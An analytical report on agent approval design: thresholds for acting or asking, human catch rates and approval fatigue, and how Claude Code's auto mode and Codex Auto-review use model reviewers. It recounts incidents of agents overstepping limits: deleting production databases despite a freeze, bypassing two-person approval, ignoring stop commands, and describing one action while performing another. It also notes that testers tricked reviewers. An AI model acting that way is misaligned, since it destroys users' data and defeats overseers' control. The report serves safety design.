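| Execute | The action only reads data; it makes one limited change; an earlier step has settled any doubt; it makes a routine change that someone can reverse |
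| Ask | An important detail is missing; the agent's authority is unclear; the action is irreversible and has a large effect; more than one target fits; nobody has checked the current situation |
| Refuse | The action leaks data, destroys audit records, steals credentials, targets a person for harm or disables a service |

If an agent is told to cancel a booking and finds two, it should ask the user which one they mean. If it finds only one, it should still ask before cancelling, because the cancellation is irreversible.

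The model assigns probabilities to executing, asking and refusing. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking. It executes if the result reaches a threshold and asks the user if it doesn't. For example, if the probabilities are 60% for executing, 30% for asking and 10% for refusing, the result is 0.6/0.9, or about 67%, so the model asks at a threshold of 68% and executes at a threshold of 50%. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the model, but this doesn't affect refusals.

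Chen and colleagues' model made the right choice on 91.0% of 1,436 test actions. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, did so on 72.7%.

| Model | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.7% | 57.8% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled according to the same fourteen patterns, and the other models were not. On an email service left out of that training, it scored 85.4% against 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, a narrower lead, and it stopped to ask the user on 16.5% of the actions it should have executed. Two language models produced the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The scores therefore measure agreement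 with those labels, not how well a model prevents harm.

Chen and colleagues found the threshold that minimized the sum of the two error rates for each service. It was 78% for a password manager but only 38% for a support-ticket system. By Horvitz's reasoning, if the model's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 78% is right only if a missed question is about 3.5 times as bad as a needless one. That is far too low for the trip, where the threshold should be about 99.8% if every missed question lost a $300 ticket and a needless one cost $0.50. A developer should therefore base the threshold on how bad each error is, not just on how often each occurs.

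The model can also take a user's standing preferences into account. A cautious user might require confirmation before any irreversible step, while another might approve certain routine work in advance. In a test on 100 such cases, outdated or contradictory preferences reduced the model's accuracy from 87% to 81% and raised the rate at which it failed to ask when it should have from 5.7% to 12%.

### Where weighing costs fails

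The agent usually estimates its own chance of error, and that estimate may be wrong. Suppose 1% of its cancellations are mistaken but it estimates only 0.1%. Even with a perfect reviewer, it would expect a prompt to save $0.30, less than the $0.50 the prompt costs, and would cancel without asking. The user would be $2.50 worse off per trip, on average, than if it had asked. When an agent misreads an email, the misreading will often make it both wrong and confident. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing diseases, where mistakes matter more.

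This is more a problem with the inputs than with the arithmetic. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave AI reviewers the chance of an error in a draft, the time needed to check each line and the time lost if they missed an error. Checking every line took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average if the chance of an error was above 4.5%. The reviewers checked more as the stated chance rose. At 5%, where a full check was only slightly better than none, 54% of them checked every line. For the trip, the developer could supply an error rate from trial runs and have the agent use the higher of that rate and its own estimate.

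It can also be unclear what counts as an error. Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer and label the same 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe, but the "cautious" one labeled only 45 safe. Real people may differ less or more than this, but using a single value of p assumes an agreed standard of harm, which doesn't exist for many actions.

Horvitz defined utility as value for the user, which leaves out losses to anyone else. Suppose 2% of the agent's messages to the organiser contain a serious mistake and the user would catch half of them. If a mistake costs her $10 in embarrassment, a prompt saves her $0.10 on average, which isn't worth $0.50 of her time. If the mistake also costs the organiser $200 to move a session, the prompt saves $2.10 in total. Including the organiser's loss in L corrects the calculation, but the user may still overlook a mistake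 that affects only the organiser, because she reads the message mainly for her own purposes.

A deeper objection is that some permissions shouldn't be weighed against benefits. An agent might be able to save its user $200 by logging in to her partner's airline account and using his voucher. If it only compared benefits with risks, a large enough saving would always outweigh a small chance that he objects. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, argue that authorisation can't be "only a soft penalty that sufficiently large utility can offset". In their framework, the agent first excludes every action it has no permission for, then chooses the most useful of the rest. It keeps a record of permissions that only verified consent can change. The user's past behaviour doesn't count as consent, however strongly it suggests that she would agree. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence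 Becomes Agency*, likewise separates what would help the user from the agent's mandate, which is the authority she has given it and can take back.

Tang and colleagues add a second limit, which rules out any action too likely to cause a severe loss, whatever its average benefit. This limit is less strict than it looks because the agent still has to estimate that likelihood. The permission record is firmer, since software can check whether the user authorised a cancellation without relying on the agent's confidence.

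With fixed permissions, a user can miss opportunities when she can't be reached. If a good fare expires in ten minutes and the agent has no authority to buy it, she loses the fare even if she would have said yes. In Tang and colleagues' framework, an agent without permission to act may still be able to ask for it, but that doesn't help when nobody answers. The user can prevent some of these losses by authorising purchases up to a certain price in advance. This is better than letting the agent infer her consent from the potential savings, because she sets the limit and knows what she has agreed to.

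## How well people approve, watch and interrupt agents

At a catch rate of 13.6%, the approval prompt in the $300 ticket example cost more than it saved. That rate comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested its model reviewer on the same commands.

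| | Model reviewer blocked it | Model reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic gives the overall catches and the counts for the two kinds of disagreement between tester and model. The other counts follow by subtraction. The testers would have added little as a second check. If either reviewer could have blocked a command, the two together would have stopped 943, only six more than the model alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that the model missed, a lower rate than for the commands it caught.

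People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click through quickly.

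Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. These testers missed about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh, whereas the reviewer in Turan's simulation caught everything until he tired. Even with half as many prompts, users would probably still approve most dangerous commands. On the earlier figures for the $300 ticket, a prompt costs $0.50 and prevents an average loss of $0.51 at a catch rate of 17%, but only $0.15 at a catch rate of 5%.

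### What a test with nothing at stake can show

The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who knows she is in a test environment might approve a command that deletes everything, but read much more carefully if the command could delete a year of her own work. This is a good reason to think that 13.6% is too low for developers working on their own projects. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

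The test may have put the people at a disadvantage to the model, whose verdict doesn't depend on having something to lose. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier to recognise than many real ones. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic's model reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers wrongly refused commands. Since a tester could catch every dangerous command by refusing every prompt, the results can't show how well the testers told good commands from bad.

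The experiment shows that people can approve a dangerous command even when it is in front of them with a button to refuse it. This is strong evidence against assuming that people review a command whenever they are asked to approve it, though it is weak evidence of exactly how often any other group of users would catch one.

Another experiment found a far higher rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of this overreach. A model reviewer blocked about 54%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

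Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the actions were bad, so participants were often reminded that refusing was sometimes right. They had also just practised on examples of the same kinds of action, and the prompts described everyday events instead of computer commands. Real users have more reason to be careful than Anthropic's testers, who had nothing to protect, but they see bad actions much less often than Yan's participants did. The catch rate clearly depends on the conditions, so a developer can't assume that either figure will hold for a new product.

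### What users do with real prompts

Usage data come from people whose own work is at risk. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic reported a figure of 93% in an earlier post. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

The gap shows that users don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better draft. To show that people judge plans better than commands, Anthropic would have to know how many rejected plans were bad and how many bad plans users accepted.

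Many users also turn prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

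Sixty-two percent of users had either used bypassPermissions, the mode that removes nearly all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. The 97% approval rate therefore leaves out many of the decisions that users no longer wanted to make. A company that counts only answered prompts will miss the actions that ran without one.

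*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had automatic approval switched on, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, and even a careful user can't tell from the prompt what that code does.

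Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged, using only sessions from users who had agreed to the use of their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

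The users in this comparison had something at stake, but they chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags attempts that the model reviewer then blocks, those harmless sessions count toward the auto mode group and lower its percentage. The result agrees with the experiment, but it can't show how much of the difference the choice of mode caused.

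### Whether people review plans better than steps

If users pay more attention to plans than to prompts, a developer might ask them to approve the whole plan once and drop the other prompts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested how much people help at each stage. They divided 248 people into four groups. One group let the agent plan and act alone, another could edit the plan, a third checked each action as the agent carried out the plan, and the fourth did both. Everyone worked on the same six simulated tasks, three with a good plan and three with a flawed one.

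The table gives the share of people in each group whose task ended correctly.

| Task | Agent alone | Edited the plan | Checked the steps | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Booking a return flight (good plan) | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (good plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
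| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The currency exchange plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. Some people who could edit the plan noticed this and split the step. When the plan was already good, editing tended to make it worse. Plans for setting alarms started with the top rating of 5 and fell to an average of 4.3 among people who only edited them.

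The plan for the trip to Japan was good, but while carrying it out, the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Nobody could have caught this mistake by reviewing the plan. People who checked the steps could correct it, but more than three-quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

Averaged over all six tasks, the differences between the groups could be due to chance. He and colleagues conclude that checking steps helped more consistently than editing plans. Taking part in both stages took more mental effort, and people became less confident in the stage they took part in.

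The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. About half the answers were right in every group. Participants trusted most plans, including the flawed ones, so 75% to 97% of answers were right for the good plans but only 3% to 27% for the flawed plans. One reason may be that the model wrote every plan as a neat, numbered list that covered most of the request.

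The trust score makes people's judgment look worse than it was, because it counted trust as a mistake whenever a plan had less than the top rating. The plan for paying a credit card bill was rated 3, yet the agent working alone completed that task 78% of the time, so most people who trusted the plan to work would have been right about the result.

The results may not apply to current agents for other reasons too. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's, and nobody could change the plan once the agent had started to act. More importantly, the researchers chose the tasks, so participants had no preferences of their own to check the plan against. A traveller who reads a plan for her own trip can see that the agent assumed she would fly in the morning, and only she knows that she would rather arrive the evening before. Letting users correct such assumptions is probably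 the main reason to show them a plan, and the study couldn't measure that benefit.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a smaller study, reports that users relied on the agent too much, and more so when they saw an overview of the process than when they saw each step. An outline of the trip that reads "find flight, book flight, cancel old ticket" looks correct even if the agent has selected the wrong old ticket. So the plan is a good place to ask the user what she wants, but it can't replace a prompt that shows her the actual booking before the agent cancels it.

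### Watching and interrupting

People can also supervise an agent without approval prompts, by letting it run and stopping it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code suggests that users move towards this approach with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is the work Claude does before it next stops).

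Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same finding differently, stating that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but the increase was only four interruptions per 100 turns.

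A higher interruption rate doesn't prove better oversight, because it doesn't account for how many mistakes the agent made. Suppose a new user's agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and she stops 5 of them. An experienced user gives her agent harder work, and it makes 30 mistakes in 100 turns, of which she stops 9. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches 30% of the mistakes instead of 50%. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain part of the rise.

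Some interruptions may also replace refusals. A user who sees a prompt can correct the agent by refusing, but once she approves actions automatically, she has to interrupt it to make the same correction. Longer turns would also raise the share of turns that users interrupt. If an experienced user's turns last twice as long, she interrupts less often per hour at 9% of turns than a new user does at 5%. The averages also don't show whether the same people approve automatically and interrupt, so the users who approve everything automatically might be the ones who never check what the agent is doing.

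In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Users had received enough help in 7% of cases, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Correcting an agent is a form of oversight, but stopping it because it is slow usually isn't.

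People overseeing agents need to notice mistakes that automatic checks miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the failed checks, but they often missed the defects that the checks didn't catch, while remaining highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it.

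In interviews for the same research, people described staying busy with an agent without examining its work. One said that a long exchange can consist mostly of answers such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". In a log, that user would look very involved. While the agent booked her trip, the traveler would probably interrupt if the airline's website displayed an error, but a booking for the wrong Tuesday would look much like a correct one.

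Even a user who sees a mistake may not act on it. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reported that when an agent kept working after an error, they expected it to correct itself later and overlooked where the problem had started. To find the cause, they usually skimmed the whole history and then reread it from the beginning. The most frequent agent error in that study was describing one action and carrying out another. A user who reads only the agent's commentary can therefore miss an error, such as when the agent describes the right flight but books a different one.

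The agent can sometimes make up for this by stopping itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help because the user doesn't have to notice a problem first, but they don't help when the agent is confident and wrong. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

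Anthropic recommends that regulators not require people to approve every action, and that rules focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the first recommendation. The second still needs evidence that people intervene in time, which interruption rates can't provide.

### What users could know, see, stop and undo

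Reports of real accidents show why people sometimes can't intervene. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They identified 12 ways the interaction between people and agents failed, and one incident could involve several. They rated autonomy as low if the user took part in each contribution the agent made, and high if the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or observed. They rated 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high.

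| What went wrong | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **While the agent worked** | | |
| People didn't know they were dealing with an AI system, or what its role was | 88 | 25 |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Users couldn't see what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |
| Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
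| The agent did more than the user had asked | 261 | 91 |
| **After an error** | | |
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 38 |
| People could see the problem but had no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 |
| People couldn't undo the harm or get it put right | 42 | 20 |
| **Over a longer period** | | |
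| The agent's behaviour drifted from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Permission for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
| Users came to depend on the agent in an unhealthy way | 54 | 5 |

Users often didn't know what they had authorised. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with the journalist's card. While Claude Cowork tidied a desktop, the user couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. A prompt that listed the files might have prevented this, but a general request for permission to tidy the desktop probably wouldn't have.

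In two incidents, people could not stop an agent in time, for different reasons. An agent running in the programming tool Cursor deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, which left no time to react. In the other incident, an alignment director at Meta saw an OpenClaw agent deleting emails and repeatedly told it to stop from a phone, but it carried on. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

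Whether people can undo the harm depends on what the agent has left intact. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed someone other than its user from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. That person had never dealt with the agent or its user, so no prompt or off switch on the user's screen could have helped them object.

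The Replit case shows the weakness of a limit that exists only as an instruction. In July 2025, a company founder had clearly and repeatedly told Replit's coding agent not to make changes during a freeze. The agent deleted the company's live production database anyway, and afterwards reported that it had done so without permission. The founder learned of the deletion only once it was complete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that the agent treats such a prohibition as one request among others.

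Amazon had a stronger control, which normally required two people to approve changes to live systems. In December 2025, its Kiro agent bypassed that control because it had inherited the elevated access of the engineer who assigned it a bug. The agent then deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, taking a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards, although this was at least the second such disruption within months. A user who lets the trip agent act from her own account creates a similar risk, because the airline's system can't tell her decisions from the agent's.

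All 12 kinds of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues infer that reducing autonomy changes the form a failure takes instead of preventing it. Their data can't establish that, because the databases contain only reported failures and don't show how many tasks went well at either level. Failures could be much rarer with less autonomy even if every kind still occurs.

The analysis also can't show whether approval works, because systems count as high autonomy whether the user approves a plan or only sees a summary at the end. And if a user refused a bad action in time, there was probably no incident to report. Many of the low-autonomy cases involved chatbots, and most high-autonomy ones were more recent, so some differences may come from the products. The incidents are most useful as a checklist for a particular design. The developer of the trip agent can use the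 table to ask, for example, how many seconds the user would have between seeing the wrong booking and losing the ticket.

### Fewer decisions, better notices and undo

One remedy for too many prompts is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, and that permissions then depend on each action's risk. These are ideas for future research, and the study didn't test whether they improve approval decisions.

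Yan did test something similar. One group of participants set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably reduce total time once setting them was included. This group also blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model reviewer.

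This was mostly because people didn't make decisions in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was working. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants who set rules approved overreach more often than those who set none. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

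The result weakens the case for a settings page that offers "ask" as the safe choice, but it matters less for rules that settle a decision in advance. A user who tells the trip agent never to cancel any booking except the one she has selected doesn't have to spot a wrong cancellation later. Yan's categories were also very broad. Someone who wants an agent to buy a plane ticket can't choose "never" for spending money, but she could set a price limit.

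Developers can also group several questions into one interruption. In *Calm Agent*, a position paper, Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose that agents keep working in the background and save questions that aren't urgent for when the user returns. They warn that grouping reduces interruptions but may delay an urgent decision. On the trip, the agent could ask about the seat and the meal in one later message, but it would need to ask immediately about a fare that expires in ten minutes. *Calm Agent* illustrates the approach with a desktop prototype but doesn't measure whether people make better decisions with it.

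The evidence is better for notices that appear when something goes wrong. In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested one design with 30 people who solved arithmetic problems while an agent filled in a spreadsheet. They had the agent make two errors in each column. Sidekick shows a small window that changes from green to yellow, orange and red as failed actions accumulate, and it pauses the agent at red. When the user returns to the agent, Sidekick replays what happened with a spoken summary.

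| Display | Average errors left | Switches between tasks | Seconds spent monitoring per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat window | 2.51 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Chat with short text updates at the side | 2.32 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Sidekick | 1.31 | 12.5 | 8.6 |

People left about half as many errors with Sidekick as with the chat window. They didn't spend significantly more time monitoring, and they did no worse at the arithmetic. The text updates barely helped, partly because people couldn't read and calculate at the same time. The text display also never changed colour, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine".

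The same thing could happen with Sidekick. Its colours depend on a model's judgment of whether each action achieved what the agent intended. If the agent has misunderstood which week the user is travelling, every step may succeed and the window will stay green while the agent books the wrong flight. The experiment used simple spreadsheet errors, with penalties the researchers had adjusted so that people would bother to check. Chang and colleagues give good evidence that a well-timed signal can direct attention, but only towards errors the system can detect.

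A redesigned interface also helped the 12 participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* find errors faster. Finding an error sooner is useful while the agent is still comparing fares, but once it has cancelled a ticket, speed helps only if someone can reverse the cancellation.

Undo would help with mistakes that no prompt or notice catches in time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends checkpoints and rollback for other actions as well as code, so that developers don't have to catch every problem before approving an action. None of these experiments measured how much harm undo prevents. The incidents suggest that undo has to be built in before the agent acts, because an undo button can't restore a backup that the agent has deleted.

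For the trip, the agent could choose a new fare that can be cancelled free for 24 hours and keep the old ticket until that period is nearly over. The message to the organiser could wait in the outbox for ten minutes. Both delays help only if the user notices the mistake, but they give her more time to do so. She would probably spot a wrong date in a confirmation email within a day, but she would catch a mistake in the message only if she happened to look at it within the ten minutes.

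## Letting a model approve actions in the user's place

If people miss most dangerous actions, a developer can have an AI model answer the approval prompts. Claude Code's auto mode does this, and so does a feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A model can also answer the agent's questions as it predicts the user would. The evidence is better for automated approval than for automated answers, because recognising a dangerous command takes much less knowledge of the user than choosing a flight for her.

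### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes a fixed order in which Claude Code handles each action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a type of action, forbid it or require a prompt. It sets aside any rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python program.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit most files in the working folder, without further review.
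3. A second Claude model judges nearly everything else. Its quick first pass gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If that pass flags the action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
4. If the model blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route, not a way around the block.
5. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in question.

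A separate program scans the results of the agent's tools, such as web pages and files, before the agent reads them. If a page seems to contain instructions meant to take control of the agent, the program adds a warning.

The model reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and a hostile web page can't influence the reviewer directly. But the reviewer also can't check many facts. When the trip agent tries to cancel a booking, the reviewer has the user's request but not the email that shows which booking is for the conference.

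Anthropic makes up for some of this by requiring users to be specific. By default, the reviewer stops the agent from deleting things it didn't create unless the user has named them. If it treated bookings the same way, "rebook my conference trip" probably wouldn't permit the agent to cancel a flight, but "cancel my flight on 12 May" probably would. Permission that the user types normally covers one action, while a prohibition lasts until the user lifts it. Unlike a fixed rule, though, a typed prohibition can be missed, because the reviewer has to find it in the conversation each time and Claude Code may drop the message when it shortens a long session.

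If the review returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action, whereas AutoGen allows the action when the answer is empty. In March 2026, Claude Code ended a run with no user present after too many blocked actions. It now refuses the actions but lets the agent keep working.

### False alarms and missed harm

In March, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on the 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The results show the benefits and drawbacks of the second pass.

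| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose the reviewer judges 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The second pass prevents about 809 false alarms but lets through about one more harmful action. If each false alarm cost the user 50 cents' worth of time and each harmful action cost the user a $300 ticket, the second pass would save about $405 and lose $312. But the agent usually recovers from a false alarm by itself. If each false alarm caused only five cents' worth of delay, the second pass would save about $40, and the stricter first pass would be better on its own.

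This calculation leaves out the limit of twenty blocks, after which the prompts return. A reviewer with an 8.5% false alarm rate would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, and one with a 0.4% rate would reach it after about 5,000. The right balance depends on how harmful the actions are, so a company that sets one balance for everybody will be too lenient for some tasks.

The 17% figure is also based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since moved to a newer reviewing model and strengthened the system after outside firms attacked it in tests, so the current rate may be lower.

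In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. On the trip, it might similarly treat "sort out my flights" as permission to cancel one.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for one business plan. In its March 2026 announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments. An administrator had to approve auto mode before use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026).

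On 14 August, Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large organisations and cloud customers still had to opt in. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs still begin in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

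In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This brings automated approval to people who have never programmed. Anthropic tested the feature before extending it, but its published figures cover only Claude Code.

Auto mode also steers Claude away from asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, which gives the user fewer chances to state preferences. A reviewer model may stop the agent from cancelling the wrong ticket, but it can't supply a preference the user hasn't stated, such as a dislike of early flights.

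### How Codex Auto-review differs

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the internet, and it must ask permission to go further. With Auto-review on, those requests go to a separate Codex agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

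| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions beyond reading files and editing the working folder | Requests to leave the sandbox, and tool calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
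| What happens at the limit | Claude Code asks the user | Codex ends the turn |

The Codex reviewer can also look things up itself, as long as it doesn't change anything. In the trip example, it could read the confirmation email and notice that the agent had picked the wrong booking. But looking things up also exposes it to more misleading text, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes tricked it into approving commands.

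One reviewer model refused 90.3% of artificial examples in which an agent went too far. Anthropic's reviewer stopped 83% of 52 real examples, but the two sets are too different to show which reviewer is better.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox's limits do stay the same, but an agent that used to wait for a person no longer does. The reviewer never examines actions that the sandbox already allows. If the user has let the agent use an airline tool freely, the agent can cancel a ticket without review.

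Users choose whether to use Auto-review. In August 2026, OpenAI added an option that turns it on for a single session, according to *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026). If the reviewer refuses an action the user wants, the user can approve one more attempt, but the reviewer checks that attempt too and may refuse again.

### Reading the data on flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The figures could differ this much even if the two modes were equally safe.

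Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and six in each contain serious harm. The safety system flags 95 of the manual sessions, including those six, so 6.3% of the flagged sessions are harmful. It flags 250 of the auto mode sessions, because attempts that the reviewer blocked also look alarming. The six harmful sessions are then 2.4% of those flagged, although both modes have the same true rate of serious harm. Anthropic doesn't say that this happened, but ruling it out would require a random sample of all sessions.

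The model that graded the sessions may have introduced another bias. It scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The second score requires the same judgement that auto mode's reviewer most often got wrong. If both models interpret "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history, the reviewer allows the action and the grader doesn't count the harm as unrequested. Having people grade some of the sessions would show how often this happens.

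The gap appeared at every level of severity that Anthropic checked, so it doesn't depend on where the company drew the line for serious harm. But the same selection and grading problems apply at every level. The controlled experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence for auto mode.

### Models that answer as the user would

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person. Developers mostly use simulated users to test agents, but when a model writes the answers for a proxy such as AutoGen's in NEVER mode, the agent acts on those answers.

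*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators playing customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely simulators resembled people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

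The simulators made the agent's job too easy because they supplied more details at once than people did and were less likely to complain when something went wrong. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. These habits are a particular problem in a user proxy, since part of the user's job is to object. In a small trial, prompting a simulator to behave more like the people made some features more realistic but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6. But the human participants were also playing a role, so the study doesn't show how either group compares with travellers spending their own money.

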